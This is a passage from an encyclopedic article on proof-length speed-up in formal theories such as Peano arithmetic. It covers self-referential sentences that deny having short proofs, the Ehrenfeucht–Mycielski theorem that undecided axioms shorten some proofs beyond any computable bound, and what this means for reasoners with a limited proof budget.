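# Proof-length speed-up between formal theories and its consequences for reasoners with limited resources

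## What a formal theory is and how the length of a proof is measured

In mathematical logic, adding an axiom to a formal theory can shorten, sometimes enormously, the proofs of sentences that the theory could already prove. This is called proof-length speed-up. Besides yielding new theorems, the axiom allows a person or machine to prove some old theorems whose original proofs they could never have written out.

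Peano arithmetic is the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. Let N be 10^81, which on a crude estimate is more than the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe. Logicians can construct an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than N symbols". Calude and Staiger (2022) point out in *Long and short proofs* that if Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction, every proof of this sentence in Peano arithmetic has at least N symbols, so nobody could write one down even with a symbol on each particle. Such a proof does exist. It goes through all the shorter strings of symbols and verifies that none of them proves the sentence. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction, the sentence has a proof of ordinary length, and that length hardly depends on N so long as N has a short description.

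### Theories, codes and incompleteness

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with fixed rules of inference, where an algorithm can tell whether a given sentence is an axiom. An algorithm can therefore also check any proposed proof line by line. The letter T stands for any such theory.

The weakest theory that matters for this subject is Robinson arithmetic, or Q. It has seven axioms, in which Sx means the number after x. They state that zero is not the successor of anything, that different numbers have different successors, that every number except zero is a successor, and that addition and multiplication obey the rules x + 0 = x, x + Sy = S(x + y), x · 0 = 0 and x · Sy = x + (x · y). Q can verify any particular sum, but Oberhoff (2024) notes in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* that it cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds induction. For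 every formula P, it has an axiom stating that if P holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then P holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these induction axioms, all of the same recognisable form. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is much stronger. Numbers can be defined as certain sets, so ZF proves everything that PA proves, and with the axiom of choice it suffices for all ordinary mathematics.

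Arithmetic is about numbers and proofs are strings of symbols, so a theory of arithmetic can deal with proofs only by coding them as numbers. Kurt Gödel's 1931 code used products of powers of primes. Oberhoff prefers a simpler code, which treats the k signs of the alphabet as digits and reads each string as a number in base k, much as hexadecimal notation uses the letters A to F as digits. The alphabet includes a new-line sign to separate the lines of a proof, and a proof of m symbols becomes a number of m digits. Because an algorithm can check proofs, and because Q can represent every computable function, there is an arithmetical formula Prf_T(x, y), the proof predicate, that is true exactly when x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y. For any two particular numbers, Q proves or refutes this formula. The statement "y has a proof in T" is the formula ∃x Prf_T(x, y). If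 a proof exists, Q can prove this formula using the proof's code, but if none exists, there may be no way to establish this within the theory, since there are infinitely many values of x to rule out.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In an inconsistent theory every sentence has a proof, usually a short one, because anything can be inferred once a contradiction has been derived. An axiom that shortens proofs by introducing a contradiction is worthless, so we can trust the shorter proofs only as far as we have grounds for believing that the new axiom does not do this. Using the proof predicate, we can write the consistency of a theory T as an arithmetical sentence, Con(T), which means that no number is the code of a proof in T of a contradiction.

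Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 form, states that every consistent theory containing Q leaves some sentence undecided, meaning that the theory neither proves nor refutes it. The second states that a consistent theory T containing PA does not prove Con(T). Both theorems are about what can be proved in a given theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading them as showing that some truths have no proof at all, since any sentence undecided in T has a one-line proof in a theory that takes it as an axiom.

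The encyclopedia also distinguishes two uses of the word "undecidable". A sentence may be undecidable in a theory, in the sense just given (the word "undecided" avoids the confusion). A theory is undecidable if no algorithm determines, for an arbitrary sentence, whether the theory proves it. Every consistent theory T containing Q is undecidable, which follows quickly from the first incompleteness theorem. Suppose an algorithm decides what T proves. We could then go through all sentences in order, adding each one to T unless T and the sentences already added refute it. Each step only requires checking whether T proves a certain implication, which the algorithm can do. The result would be a consistent theory that contains Q, has axioms an algorithm can recognise, and leaves no sentence undecided, which the first theorem rules out. Simpson (2008), in *Notes on Undecidability and Incompleteness*,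 extends the conclusion to theories in other languages, including set theory, that can interpret Q.

### Counting symbols

The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, writes ||φ||_T for the length of the shortest proof of the sentence φ in T, and sets ||φ||_T to infinity when T does not prove φ. The length of the sentence itself is |φ|. Since a proof contains the sentence it proves, ||φ||_T is never smaller than |φ|. Proofs also combine cheaply. Given a proof of φ and a proof of "if φ then ψ", one more line yields ψ, so that

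||ψ||_T ≤ ||φ||_T + ||φ → ψ||_T + |ψ| + c

for some constant c.

The subscript refers to the axioms, not just to the theorems that follow from them. Daoud and Pakhomov (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, compare two sets of axioms for the arithmetic of addition alone. The two sets have the same theorems, but some sentences with short proofs from one set have proofs from the other that are longer by at least a double exponential.

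Some of the literature counts lines instead of symbols. A proof has at most as many lines as symbols, but a bound on the lines gives no bound on the symbols, because a single line may contain an arbitrarily long formula. For example, a theory with the axiom "A(x) for all x" can prove A(n) for each n in the same fixed number of lines, however many symbols it takes to write n. A finite search can determine whether φ has a proof of at most m symbols. But Buss (1989), in *The Undecidability of k-Provability*, showed that no general algorithm can determine whether φ has a proof of at most k lines, at least in the sequent calculus, a standard system of logical rules. There are only finitely many patterns of inference with k lines, but there is no limit in advance on the size of the terms that might fill them in.

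The length of a proof is also different from the time needed to find it. A blog post, *proving that proving is hard* (2010), points out that a lower bound on length is a stronger result than a lower bound on search time. If the shortest proof is huge, no method can produce a proof quickly, because writing it down takes too long. But a proof of 300 symbols, which takes only a moment to check, may still be very hard to find among all the strings of that length.

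The value of ||φ||_T depends slightly on the choice of logical rules. The usual systems (Hilbert-style calculi, natural deduction, the sequent calculus) can simulate one another, turning a proof of m symbols into one of at most C·m^d symbols, for constants C and d that do not depend on the sentence. Logicians therefore ignore polynomial differences. The gaps between theories are generally so much larger that a change of rules cannot create or remove them. In Daoud and Pakhomov's double exponential, for example, it alters only a constant in the exponent. The exception is the sequent calculus without its cut rule, which allows a proof to establish a lemma and then use it. Gentzen proved in 1935 that the rule is dispensable, but Pudlak shows that removing it can lengthen proofs by more than any fixed number of iterated exponentials. Comparisons of theories therefore assume that proofs may use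 lemmas.

### What counts as a speed-up

Let U be a theory stronger than T, and let f be a function on the whole numbers. U has an f-speed-up over T if some sentence φ, provable in both theories, satisfies

||φ||_T > f(||φ||_U).

If f(m) is 2^m, for instance, a sentence with a proof of 1,000 symbols in U has no proof in T of 2^1000 symbols or fewer. The strongest claim of this sort is that U has an f-speed-up over T for every computable f. In that case, no algorithm can compute an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof in T from the length of a proof in U. Gödel announced a result of this general kind in 1936. A theorem in Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (1971) implies that, when T contains Q, adding any axiom that T leaves undecided produces this speed-up. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes it as well known that a stronger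 theory has much shorter proofs of some shared theorems.

For a single fixed f the definition lets in a trivial case. Choose a theorem α of T whose shortest proof is very long, and add α itself as an axiom. It now has a proof of one line. But the saving does not spread. Suppose the shortest proof of α in T has c symbols. Any proof that uses α as an axiom becomes a proof in T once somebody pastes those c symbols in at the front, and so

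||φ||_T ≤ ||φ||_(T+α) + c

for every φ whatever. A theorem promoted to an axiom saves at most a constant. It cannot give an f-speed-up for every computable f, since it already fails for f(m) = m + c. Daoud and Pakhomov exclude the trivial case differently, by asking for an infinite sequence of sentences whose shortest proofs in the stronger theory grow without limit, with a gap of at least f for all but finitely many of them.

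Adding an axiom can never lengthen a shortest proof, because every old proof remains a proof. It can, however, lengthen the proofs that a search finds. *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving Reveals Tradeoff* (2015) reports an experiment in which researchers added theorems as axioms to randomly chosen axiom systems and compared the lengths, in deduction steps, of the proofs that automatic provers then produced. Shorter proofs were relatively rare, and longer ones were considerably more common. Presumably the additional axioms gave the provers more unhelpful inferences to try. The result concerns particular programs and not ||φ||_T.

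### Searching through every string

One can find a proof of any theorem φ of T by listing all strings of one symbol, then all strings of two symbols, and so on, and checking whether each is a proof of φ. The first proof found is a shortest one. An alphabet of k symbols gives k^m strings of length m, more than all shorter strings combined, so most of the work is in checking the longest strings. Each further symbol of length multiplies the number of strings to check by k. With an alphabet of twenty symbols, there are more than 10^80 strings of length 62.

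Besides requiring a lot of computation, this method does not stop when φ has no proof. We could make it stop if we had a computable function f such that every theorem φ of T has a proof of at most f(|φ|) symbols, where |φ| is the number of symbols in φ. No such function exists if T is undecidable. Suppose there were one. Given any sentence φ, we can compute f(|φ|) and check all strings up to that length. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ. If none is, then T does not prove φ, because a theorem would have a proof within that limit. This procedure decides, for every sentence, whether T proves it, which contradicts the assumption that T is undecidable.

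In a 1983 note, Joel Spencer called this a folk theorem, "surely known in the 1930's". Peccatte (1998) reproduces the note in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*. The theorem holds for PA and ZF, assuming that they are consistent. It does not hold for the arithmetic of addition alone or for elementary Euclidean geometry, which are decidable. A decidable theory can still require long proofs. Fischer and Rabin proved that, for a fixed c greater than zero, some true sentences of length n in the theory of the real numbers have no proof shorter than 2^(cn).

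Infinitely many theorems break a proposed limit f. If only finitely many did, a program could list them and use f for all the rest, which would make T decidable. Calude and Staiger also prove that no algorithm can recognise which theorems break the limit. If one could, T would again be decidable, because a program could answer yes for each sentence the algorithm recognised and search for proofs up to length f(|φ|) for every other. A theorem that needs a long proof is not necessarily deep. Building on work by Juris Hartmanis, Calude and Staiger show that for any computable f there is an infinite set of theorems whose members a program can recognise, although the shortest proof of each has length at least f(m), where m is the memory the program uses on that theorem. Someone who trusts the program knows that these sentences are theorems long before anyone could derive them.

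There is a maximum length for the shortest proofs of theorems with n symbols, because there are only finitely many such theorems. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, bounds this maximum using the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given size can run before halting. A program that searches for a proof of a sentence φ is only slightly larger than φ, and if it has not halted within the time the function gives for its size, it never will. The busy beaver function grows too fast for any algorithm to compute, so nobody can use this bound as a stopping rule.

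Faster search would not provide a rule for choosing the proof length n either. In 1956 Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about how quickly a machine could determine whether a sentence has a proof of n symbols. If P = NP, which is still an open question, then some algorithm can do this in time polynomial in n. That would be much faster than trying k^n strings, though Calude and Staiger caution that polynomial algorithms are not always practical.

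A reasoner with limited resources has a proof budget, which is the greatest length of proof it can search for. Suppose it tries every string of up to B symbols and finds no proof of φ. It then knows that ||φ||_T is greater than B, but not whether φ is a theorem. The shortest proof may have B + 1 symbols, or more symbols than the reasoner could ever write. T may instead refute φ, in which case a parallel search for a proof of the negation would eventually succeed. If T leaves φ undecided, both searches run forever. No algorithm can reliably distinguish an undecided sentence from a theorem with a very long proof, because combining such an algorithm with the two searches would decide T, which is impossible. Within T, the reasoner's only general option is to increase its budget. In a stronger theory its existing budget may be enough, provided it has some reason to accept the additional axiom.

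## A sentence that says it has no short proof

Logicians can construct a sentence like the one about Peano arithmetic and 10^81 symbols for any theory T containing Q and any number N. The sentence amounts to "I have no proof in T of at most N symbols". Its long and short proofs rest on different assumptions about T, and the difference in length between the proofs grows with N.

### The diagonal lemma

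Formulas of arithmetic are about numbers and have no word for "I" or "this sentence". English can manage without those words too. Take the phrase "has exactly twenty words when it follows its own quotation", and write it after its own quotation:

"Has exactly twenty words when it follows its own quotation" has exactly twenty words when it follows its own quotation.

This statement is about a string of words that turns out to be the statement itself. Anyone can check that it is true by counting the words.

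In arithmetic, codes do the work of quotation marks. Write ⌜B⌝ for the code of a formula B. Let D be the function that takes the code of a formula B(x), with one free variable x, to the code of the sentence B(⌜B(x)⌝), in which the formula's own code has replaced x. D only performs a substitution, so it is computable and Q can represent it. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula E(x) there is a sentence C such that T proves

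C ↔ E(⌜C⌝).

To find C, let H(x) be the formula E(D(x)), and let C be H(⌜H(x)⌝), which is E(D(⌜H(x)⌝)). By the definition of D, the number D(⌜H(x)⌝) is the code of H(⌜H(x)⌝), which is C. Computing one value of D is a finite calculation, so T proves that D(⌜H(x)⌝) = ⌜C⌝. Substituting ⌜C⌝ for D(⌜H(x)⌝) turns E(D(⌜H(x)⌝)) into E(⌜C⌝), as the lemma requires. Oberhoff treats the construction as running a program on its own source code. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives it from a general fixed-point theorem that also yields John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines.

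Now let Pr_T(N, x) be the formula "some string of at most N symbols is a proof in T of the sentence with code x", and apply the lemma to its negation. The result is a sentence δ such that T proves

δ ↔ ¬Pr_T(N, ⌜δ⌝).

The lemma also holds when the formula has a further variable, so we can get the sentence for each N from a single formula δ(x) by replacing x with an expression for N. δ(N) is an ordinary, if unwieldy, statement about sums and products. It refers to itself only when we read its numbers as codes.

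### A long proof and a short one

Suppose that T is consistent and contains Q. Then δ has no proof in T of at most N symbols. If p were such a proof, checking p and counting its symbols would be a finite calculation, so Q, and therefore T, would prove Pr_T(N, ⌜δ⌝). By the equivalence, T would also prove ¬δ. Since p proves δ, T would be inconsistent. Pudlak shows that if there is an efficient test for T's axioms, this contradiction would be at most polynomially longer than N, so the argument only needs T to have no contradiction up to that length.

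So δ is true, because it states that no such proof exists. This argument assumes that the formula Prf_T is true of exactly the proofs in T. It does not require T's axioms to be true, so even a consistent theory with false theorems has a true δ.

T also proves δ, by brute force. There are finitely many strings of at most N symbols, and none of them is a proof of δ. T can prove this for each string by calculation. To combine the results, T must also prove that the list of strings is complete, and Q is strong enough for that. Oberhoff shows by induction that, for every number n, Q proves that anything up to n is one of 0, 1, …, n. T can therefore prove that no string of at most N symbols is a proof of δ, and so it proves δ. This proof deals separately with every string of length N, so it is far longer than N symbols and does not conflict with the lower limit. Some sentences of this kind have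 shorter proofs than the exhaustive one, but those proofs are still longer than N symbols.

One can also reason in T about the exhaustive check without performing it. Suppose δ had no proof in T. Then it would have none of at most N symbols, and the check would succeed and yield a proof of δ. So δ has a proof. If T contains Peano arithmetic, this argument has a short proof in T, but it proves only that a proof of δ exists. Rohit Parikh published the observation in 1971. According to Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, the gap between the shortest proof of such a sentence and the shortest proof that it is provable can be made to exceed any primitive recursive function (roughly, any function computable by a program in which each loop's number of repetitions is fixed before it starts). Concluding δ from "δ has a proof in T" requires trusting T, and T has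 no short proof that justifies doing so in this case.

The axiom Con(T) makes a short proof of δ possible. The argument that a short proof of δ would make T inconsistent took a few lines and involved no checking of strings. If T can prove the general statement "for every x, if δ(x) has a proof in T of at most x symbols, then T is inconsistent", then T proves

Con(T) → ∀x δ(x).

In T + Con(T), which is T with Con(T) added as an axiom, we get ∀x δ(x) in one more line, and then δ(N) by substituting N for x.

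For the general statement, T must do more than contain Q. For any particular proof p, Q can verify that p is a proof, but T has to prove that whenever a proof exists, T can verify it. This requires induction, and containing Peano arithmetic is enough. Oberhoff calls this provability condition "the true villain of the story", because establishing it requires following the whole construction of the proof predicate. Gödel needed it in 1931 for his second incompleteness theorem, but gave only an outline and promised a sequel that never appeared. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first rigorous version in 1939. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, carried the argument out entirely within arithmetic in the proof checker Lean, for theories with only a restricted form of induction.

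T cannot prove ∀x δ(x). If it had a proof of m symbols, substituting N for x would give a proof of δ(N) only slightly longer than m symbols, and for large N that is far shorter than N symbols. So T proves each of δ(0), δ(1), δ(2) and so on, with longer and longer proofs, but cannot prove the generalisation. Since Con(T) implies the generalisation, T cannot prove Con(T) either. This argument establishes the second incompleteness theorem by counting symbols.

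### A million and a googolplex

The proof in T + Con(T) starts with a derivation of ∀x δ(x), which is the same for every N, and ends with a part that uses an expression for N a few times. Its length is therefore at most c + C·|N|, where |N| is the number of symbols in that expression and the constants c and C do not depend on N.

How we write N therefore matters. The usual notation for numbers in arithmetic is 0 with a row of S's in front, which takes 1,000,001 symbols for a million. The sentence δ(1,000,000) would then have more than a million symbols, so its proofs would be at least that long in every theory, and the extra axiom could not make them short. Pudlak instead uses nested binary expressions, such as 0 + 2·(1 + 2·1) for 6. A million has twenty binary digits, so its expression takes fewer than 200 symbols.

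A googolplex is 10^(10^100), or 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Even in binary, it is too long to write out. Arithmetic has no symbol for powers, but it has a formula that means "z is x to the power y", and Peano arithmetic proves that every power exists. We can therefore describe a googolplex briefly by using the formula twice, first for 10^100 and then for 10 to that power.

| | N = 1,000,000 | N = a googolplex |
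|---|---|---|
| Symbols in N as S…S0 | 1,000,001 | a googolplex and one |
| Binary digits in N | 20 | about 3.3 × 10^100 |
| Shortest practical way to write N | its binary expression | a description using powers |
| Every proof of δ(N) in T is longer than | a million symbols | a googolplex of symbols |
| Strings to check exhaustively (alphabet of 20 signs) | about 10^1,301,030 | about 20 to the power of a googolplex |

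When N is a million, the "short" proof is not guaranteed to be shorter than the best possible proof in T. The exhaustive proof is hopelessly long, but the lower limit only excludes proofs in T of up to a million symbols, which would fill a book of perhaps 500 pages. Without abbreviations, the "short" proof might itself run to more than a million symbols, because the constant c covers the whole definition of the proof predicate, for which Gödel used a chain of 46 definitions, and the induction that goes with it. Replacing a million with a googolplex removes the doubt. The constant c stays the same, and the proof grows only by the symbols needed to describe the larger number and prove that it exists. Any proof in T, however, must then have more than a googolplex symbols, a number too large to write out in decimal digits.

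Nearly all the numbers below a googolplex need more than 7 × 10^99 symbols in any notation that uses twenty signs, because there are too few shorter strings to describe them all. If N is one of these numbers, δ(N) is too long for anyone to write down, and so is its proof in T + Con(T), which contains δ(N). That proof is still exponentially shorter than any proof in T, roughly in the ratio of log N to N, but this doesn't help a reasoner whose limit on proof length is too small for the sentence itself.

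### Limits that grow with a function

A convenient source of large numbers with short descriptions is a fast-growing function. Let f be an increasing computable function that T can prove total, which means that T proves that f(n) exists for every n. We can then use f(n) in place of N. Call the resulting sentence δ_f(n). Every proof of it in T has more than f(n) symbols, while in T + Con(T) it has a proof of at most c + C·log n symbols. The constants now depend on f, but not on n. Once n is large enough, c + C·log n is less than n, and so

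||δ_f(n)||_T > f(n) > f(||δ_f(n)||_(T+Con(T))).

So T + Con(T) has an f-speed-up over T for every such f. For Peano arithmetic, these functions include 2^n, towers of exponentials of height n, and Ackermann's function, which eventually exceeds every primitive recursive function. Weaker theories allow fewer functions. For example, Buss recounts Parikh's proof that arithmetic with induction only for bounded formulas cannot prove that exponentiation is total.

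T need not prove f total if δ_f(n) is reworded as "for every y, if y is the value of f at n, then δ_f(n) has no proof of at most y symbols." The short proof then starts from a given y and never has to show that one exists, so the argument works for every computable f, and no computable function of the proof length in T + Con(T) bounds the proof length in T. Adding any other sentence that T leaves undecided has the same effect, by an argument without self-reference. Saitou and Noguchi's machine-checked theorem about the long proofs also allows an arbitrary computable f. It assumes slightly more than consistency: T never proves that some search succeeds when it does not. They measure a proof by its code, which in their system is roughly 2^k for a proof of k characters. To outgrow this exponential, they choose a function that starts with x and replaces the current value v with 2^v, x times.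 Its value at 2 is 16 and at 3 is 2^256. At 10^9, they suggest, it yields a true sentence that T proves, but for which no human could write or even read a proof in T.

If the limit on proof length is a function that is not computable, T may have no proof of the sentence at all. Let the limit be the busy beaver value for n, the longest time that any halting program of at most n symbols runs. Suppose T proved the resulting sentence. A program that searches for this proof would find it and halt, after at least as many steps as the proof has symbols. Once n is greater than the size of the search program, the proof would fall within the limit. T could prove this from the steps of the program's run, and so would refute the sentence it had proved. So for large n, a consistent T has no proof of the sentence of any length.

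### Gödel's original sentence

The sentence G that Gödel used in 1931 puts no limit on proof length. T proves that G is equivalent to ¬∃x Prf_T(x, ⌜G⌝), or "G has no proof in T". As *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) explains, if T proved G, it could use that proof to establish that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true. The same reasoning showed that δ is true.

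T can prove δ by checking, one by one, the finitely many strings short enough to matter, but the proof is very long. This method fails for G. T proves of each string that it is not a proof of G, but there are infinitely many strings and a proof can cover only finitely many cases, so T never proves G. In T + Con(T), the same argument gives both sentences proofs of modest length.

δ and G also differ in what ensures that T does not refute them. A consistent T cannot refute δ, because it proves δ, but it may refute G. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* rules this out by assuming that T is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true of the whole numbers. This assumption is stronger than necessary. T leaves G undecided exactly when T + Con(T) is consistent, according to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020).

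One consistent theory that fails the condition is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Adding this axiom creates no contradiction, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Since the new theory contains Peano arithmetic, it proves its own inconsistency and therefore refutes its own G. It still proves each of its sentences δ(N), all of which are true, by exhaustive checking. But adding its consistency as an axiom produces a contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves everything and its short proof of δ(N) is worthless.

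### Paradox and circularity

The sentence δ resembles the liar, "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. But δ is about proofs in T, not truth. The diagonal lemma cannot produce the liar in arithmetic, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no arithmetical formula picks out the codes of the true sentences. A finite search through strings settles whether δ is true. If T has a short enough contradiction, the search finds a proof of δ and δ is false, as can happen in an inconsistent theory. Otherwise δ is true.

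The reasoning above establishes δ in a few paragraphs, but it assumes that T is consistent, so it gives a short proof in T + Con(T). This does not make δ false, because δ only excludes short proofs in T, where that assumption is not available. T + Con(T) has a different sentence of this kind, which excludes short proofs in T + Con(T), and a short proof of that sentence needs a further axiom. The paradox arises only if we do not specify a theory. "Proof" could then mean any convincing argument, and there would be no formula to which the diagonal lemma could apply. Chow (2020), in *Complexity of proofs*, did not specify one when he replied to a question on a logicians' mailing list about theorems that are much shorter than their proofs. He offered the "old trick" of a sentence G stating that G has no proof with fewer than 10^100 symbols, and his readers would have supplied a formal theory.

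Con(T) contains neither N nor δ, yet adding it to T gives short proofs of δ(N) for every N that has a short description, so T + Con(T) does not simply assume the answer. Adding δ(1,000,000) itself as an axiom would be assuming the answer, and it would help much less. The resulting theory proves δ(1,000,000) in one line, but turning a theorem into an axiom shortens other proofs by no more than the length of the theorem's old proof. That length is vast but negligible beside a googolplex, so the theory still has no feasible proof of δ(googolplex). The saving from Con(T) has no constant limit, because T has no proof of Con(T) that could replace the axiom.

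The short proof rests on a stronger assumption than the long one, namely that T is consistent. The long proof is an exhaustive check, a calculation that uses only the axioms of Q, so someone who could complete it would know that δ is true without trusting the rest of T.

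## Why every undecided axiom shortens some proofs beyond any computable bound

Logicians designed the sentences δ(N) so that Con(T) would give them short proofs. In a two-page note of 1971, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed that speed-up does not depend on any such design. If T contains Q, any sentence that T leaves undecided will do as the new axiom, whatever its subject, and the proof needs no self-reference. Their theorem also covers theories that do not contain Q:

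If T + ¬α is undecidable, then no computable function f satisfies ||φ||_T ≤ f(||φ||_(T+α)) for every sentence φ that T proves.

The condition concerns the theory with the negation of α, although α is the axiom we want to add.

### The proof

Suppose some computable f satisfies the inequality. We can assume f never decreases, because otherwise we could replace f(m) with the largest of f(0), f(1), …, f(m). We use f to decide, for any sentence ψ, whether T + ¬α proves ψ.

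First we turn this into a question about T. If T proves "α or ψ", then T + ¬α proves ψ, since it rules out α. Conversely, suppose T + ¬α proves ψ. By the deduction theorem, which converts a proof from an extra axiom into a proof of an implication, T proves "if not α, then ψ". That is logically equivalent to "α or ψ". So

T + ¬α proves ψ exactly when T proves α ∨ ψ.

In T + α, the sentence α ∨ ψ has a proof of three lines. The first is the axiom α, the second is the logical axiom α → (α ∨ ψ), and the third is α ∨ ψ. Altogether they contain

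L(ψ) = 4|α| + 2|ψ| + c

symbols, where c counts a few connectives and brackets. If α has 1,000 symbols and ψ has 100, the proof has about 4,200. It exists for every ψ, true or false, and whether or not T proves α ∨ ψ.

If T proves α ∨ ψ, then by the inequality it has a proof of at most f(L(ψ)) symbols. We can compute that number and check every string up to that length. If one of the strings is a proof of α ∨ ψ in T, then T + ¬α proves ψ. If none is, T does not prove α ∨ ψ, so T + ¬α does not prove ψ. This finite search makes T + ¬α decidable, contrary to the assumption. This is Pudlak's proof with the constants written out.

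With f(m) = 2^m and the sentences above, the search would run through all strings of up to about 2^4200 symbols. The length of the search does not matter, because decidability requires only that it end.

Each computable f fails for infinitely many theorems of T. If it failed for only finitely many, we could add a large enough constant to f and obtain a computable function that failed for none.

### Which axioms satisfy the condition

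When T contains Q, the condition holds exactly when T does not prove α. In that case T + ¬α is consistent, since a contradiction in it would give a proof of α in T. It also contains Q, and every consistent theory that contains Q is undecidable. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* calls a theory "essentially undecidable" if, like Q, all its consistent extensions are undecidable. ZF is also essentially undecidable. If ZF is consistent, it does not prove the axiom of choice, so for every computable f, adding the axiom of choice shortens the proof of some theorem of ZF by more than f allows.

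The argument also works when the stronger theory differs from T by more than one axiom. Let U be any theory that contains T and proves some sentence α that T does not, and let k be the number of symbols in some proof of α in U. Replacing the first of the three lines with this proof adds fewer than k symbols, whatever ψ is, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Saitou and Noguchi included the theorem in their Lean development, for theories with at least a restricted form of induction. They use it to show that T has a theorem whose smallest proof code in the stronger theory is less than the base-2 logarithm of its smallest proof code in T. Measured in characters, the proof in T is exponentially longer than the one in the stronger theory.

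If a theory does not contain arithmetic, adding an undecided axiom may have a different effect from adding its negation. The group axioms, for example, leave commutativity undecided, because some groups are commutative and some are not. Calude and Staiger mention that the theory of groups is undecidable, but adding commutativity makes it decidable.

Suppose we add the axiom "some two elements do not commute" to the group axioms. Adding its negation instead gives the theory of commutative groups, which is decidable, so the theorem does not apply, and there is a computable bound. Given m, we list the finitely many sentences that have proofs of at most m symbols from the enlarged axioms. For each one, we use the decision algorithm to check whether it also holds in all commutative groups. If it does, it holds in all groups, and we search for a proof from the group axioms alone. The length of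 the longest proof we find is the bound for m.

Adding commutativity instead does produce the speed-up. A sentence is a theorem of the theory of groups exactly when it is a theorem of both the theory of commutative groups and the theory of non-commutative groups, so if both of these were decidable, the theory of groups would be too. Since the theory of groups is undecidable and the theory of commutative groups is decidable, the theory of non-commutative groups must be undecidable, as the theorem requires.

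The method used for non-commutative groups gives a computable bound on the speed-up for any T and α where T + ¬α is decidable. Together with the theorem, this shows that T + α has speed-up over T beyond every computable bound if and only if T + ¬α is undecidable.

A corresponding criterion applies to any two theories when one contains the other. Van Emde Boas's survey *Ten Years of Speedup* (1975) traced the results of Gödel, Michael Arbib, and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski to a single short lemma. The lemma implies that the speed-up occurs whenever no program can list exactly the sentences that the stronger theory proves and the weaker one does not. *Some results on measure independent Gödel speed-ups* proved the converse and concluded that a theory has a consistent extension with this speed-up exactly when it is undecidable.

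New axioms cannot shorten a decidable theory's proofs beyond every computable bound, because an algorithm can compute a limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem, and no theory proves a sentence in fewer symbols than the sentence contains. Daoud and Pakhomov calculated such a limit for the arithmetic of addition. Even with the less efficient of their two sets of axioms, every true sentence has a proof at most triple exponential in the sentence's length, so other true axioms could not shorten proofs by more than a triple exponential amount.

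### When T refutes the new axiom

The theorem requires only that T not prove α, so it also covers the case where T refutes α. T + α is then inconsistent and has a short proof of every sentence. T + ¬α has the same theorems as T, so the theorem reduces to the older result that no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. The short proofs in T + α are useless, because the negation of each sentence also has a short proof.

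If T leaves α undecided, T + α is consistent and this cannot happen. But T also leaves ¬α undecided, so when T contains Q, the theorem applies to both α and ¬α, and one of them is false.

They cannot both greatly shorten the proof of the same sentence. The deduction theorem turns a proof of φ in T + α into a proof in T of "if α, then φ", at most C times as long, where C depends only on α. It does the same for a proof from ¬α. The two implications together yield φ in a few more lines, so, with a slightly larger C,

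||φ||_T ≤ C · (||φ||_(T+α) + ||φ||_(T+¬α)).

If φ had short proofs both from α and from ¬α, we could combine them into a short proof in T.

### Which theorems get shorter proofs

By this inequality, α greatly shortens the proof of a theorem only if the theorem has no comparably short proof from ¬α. Any theorem of the form "if α, then χ" follows from ¬α in a few lines, so adding α shortens its proof by at most a constant factor. A theorem of the form α ∨ ψ, by contrast, follows at once from α, but proving it in T requires deriving ψ from ¬α, which may require a very long proof.

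Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski prove that f must fail for some disjunction α ∨ ψ by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that it never does, so their proof does not identify ψ. The choice of ψ has to depend on f, because the shortest proof of any one theorem has a fixed length, which a large enough constant function exceeds. When T contains Q, the diagonal lemma can be used to construct a suitable ψ for each f. This ψ amounts to "α ∨ ψ has no proof in T of at most f(L(ψ)) symbols". Pudlak notes that statements about consistency are more explicit examples, although the speed-up he proves for them is smaller.

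For the same reason, the theorem implies nothing about any finite collection of theorems, such as all those published so far. Some constant is larger than the lengths of all their shortest proofs in T. Finding out whether an axiom would shorten the proof of a particular published theorem requires studying that theorem.

Van Emde Boas had another reason to doubt that the result bears on mathematical practice. If the original proofs were extremely long, the shortened ones might still be too long to use. This is a fair point about speed-up in general, but it does not apply to the disjunctions, whose new proofs are only a few times as long as α and ψ together. Their relevance to practice is limited instead because nobody wants to prove them.

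### The complaint about disjunctions

Take T to be PA and α to be Con(PA). One of the sentences with a greatly shortened proof might be "PA is consistent, or program p never halts". Someone who accepts Con(PA) has no use for this sentence, since it is weaker than what they already believe. The short proof does not show whether p halts either, because the same three lines work for every program, halting or not. A proof in PA would show that p never halts, provided PA is consistent. If p did halt, PA could prove this from the steps of the run, and together with the disjunction this would yield Con(PA), which a consistent PA cannot prove. But the proof in PA may be far too long to write down. One can fairly object that an axiom is not very useful if it shortens only the proofs of sentences weaker than itself.

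Rewriting the sentences can remove the visible disjunction. By a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, Con(PA) is equivalent to the statement that a certain polynomial equation P = 0 has no solution in whole numbers, and PA can prove the equivalence. Let ψ be the statement that another equation R = 0, with different unknowns, has no solution. A sum of squares is zero only if both squares are, so "α or ψ" is equivalent to the statement that

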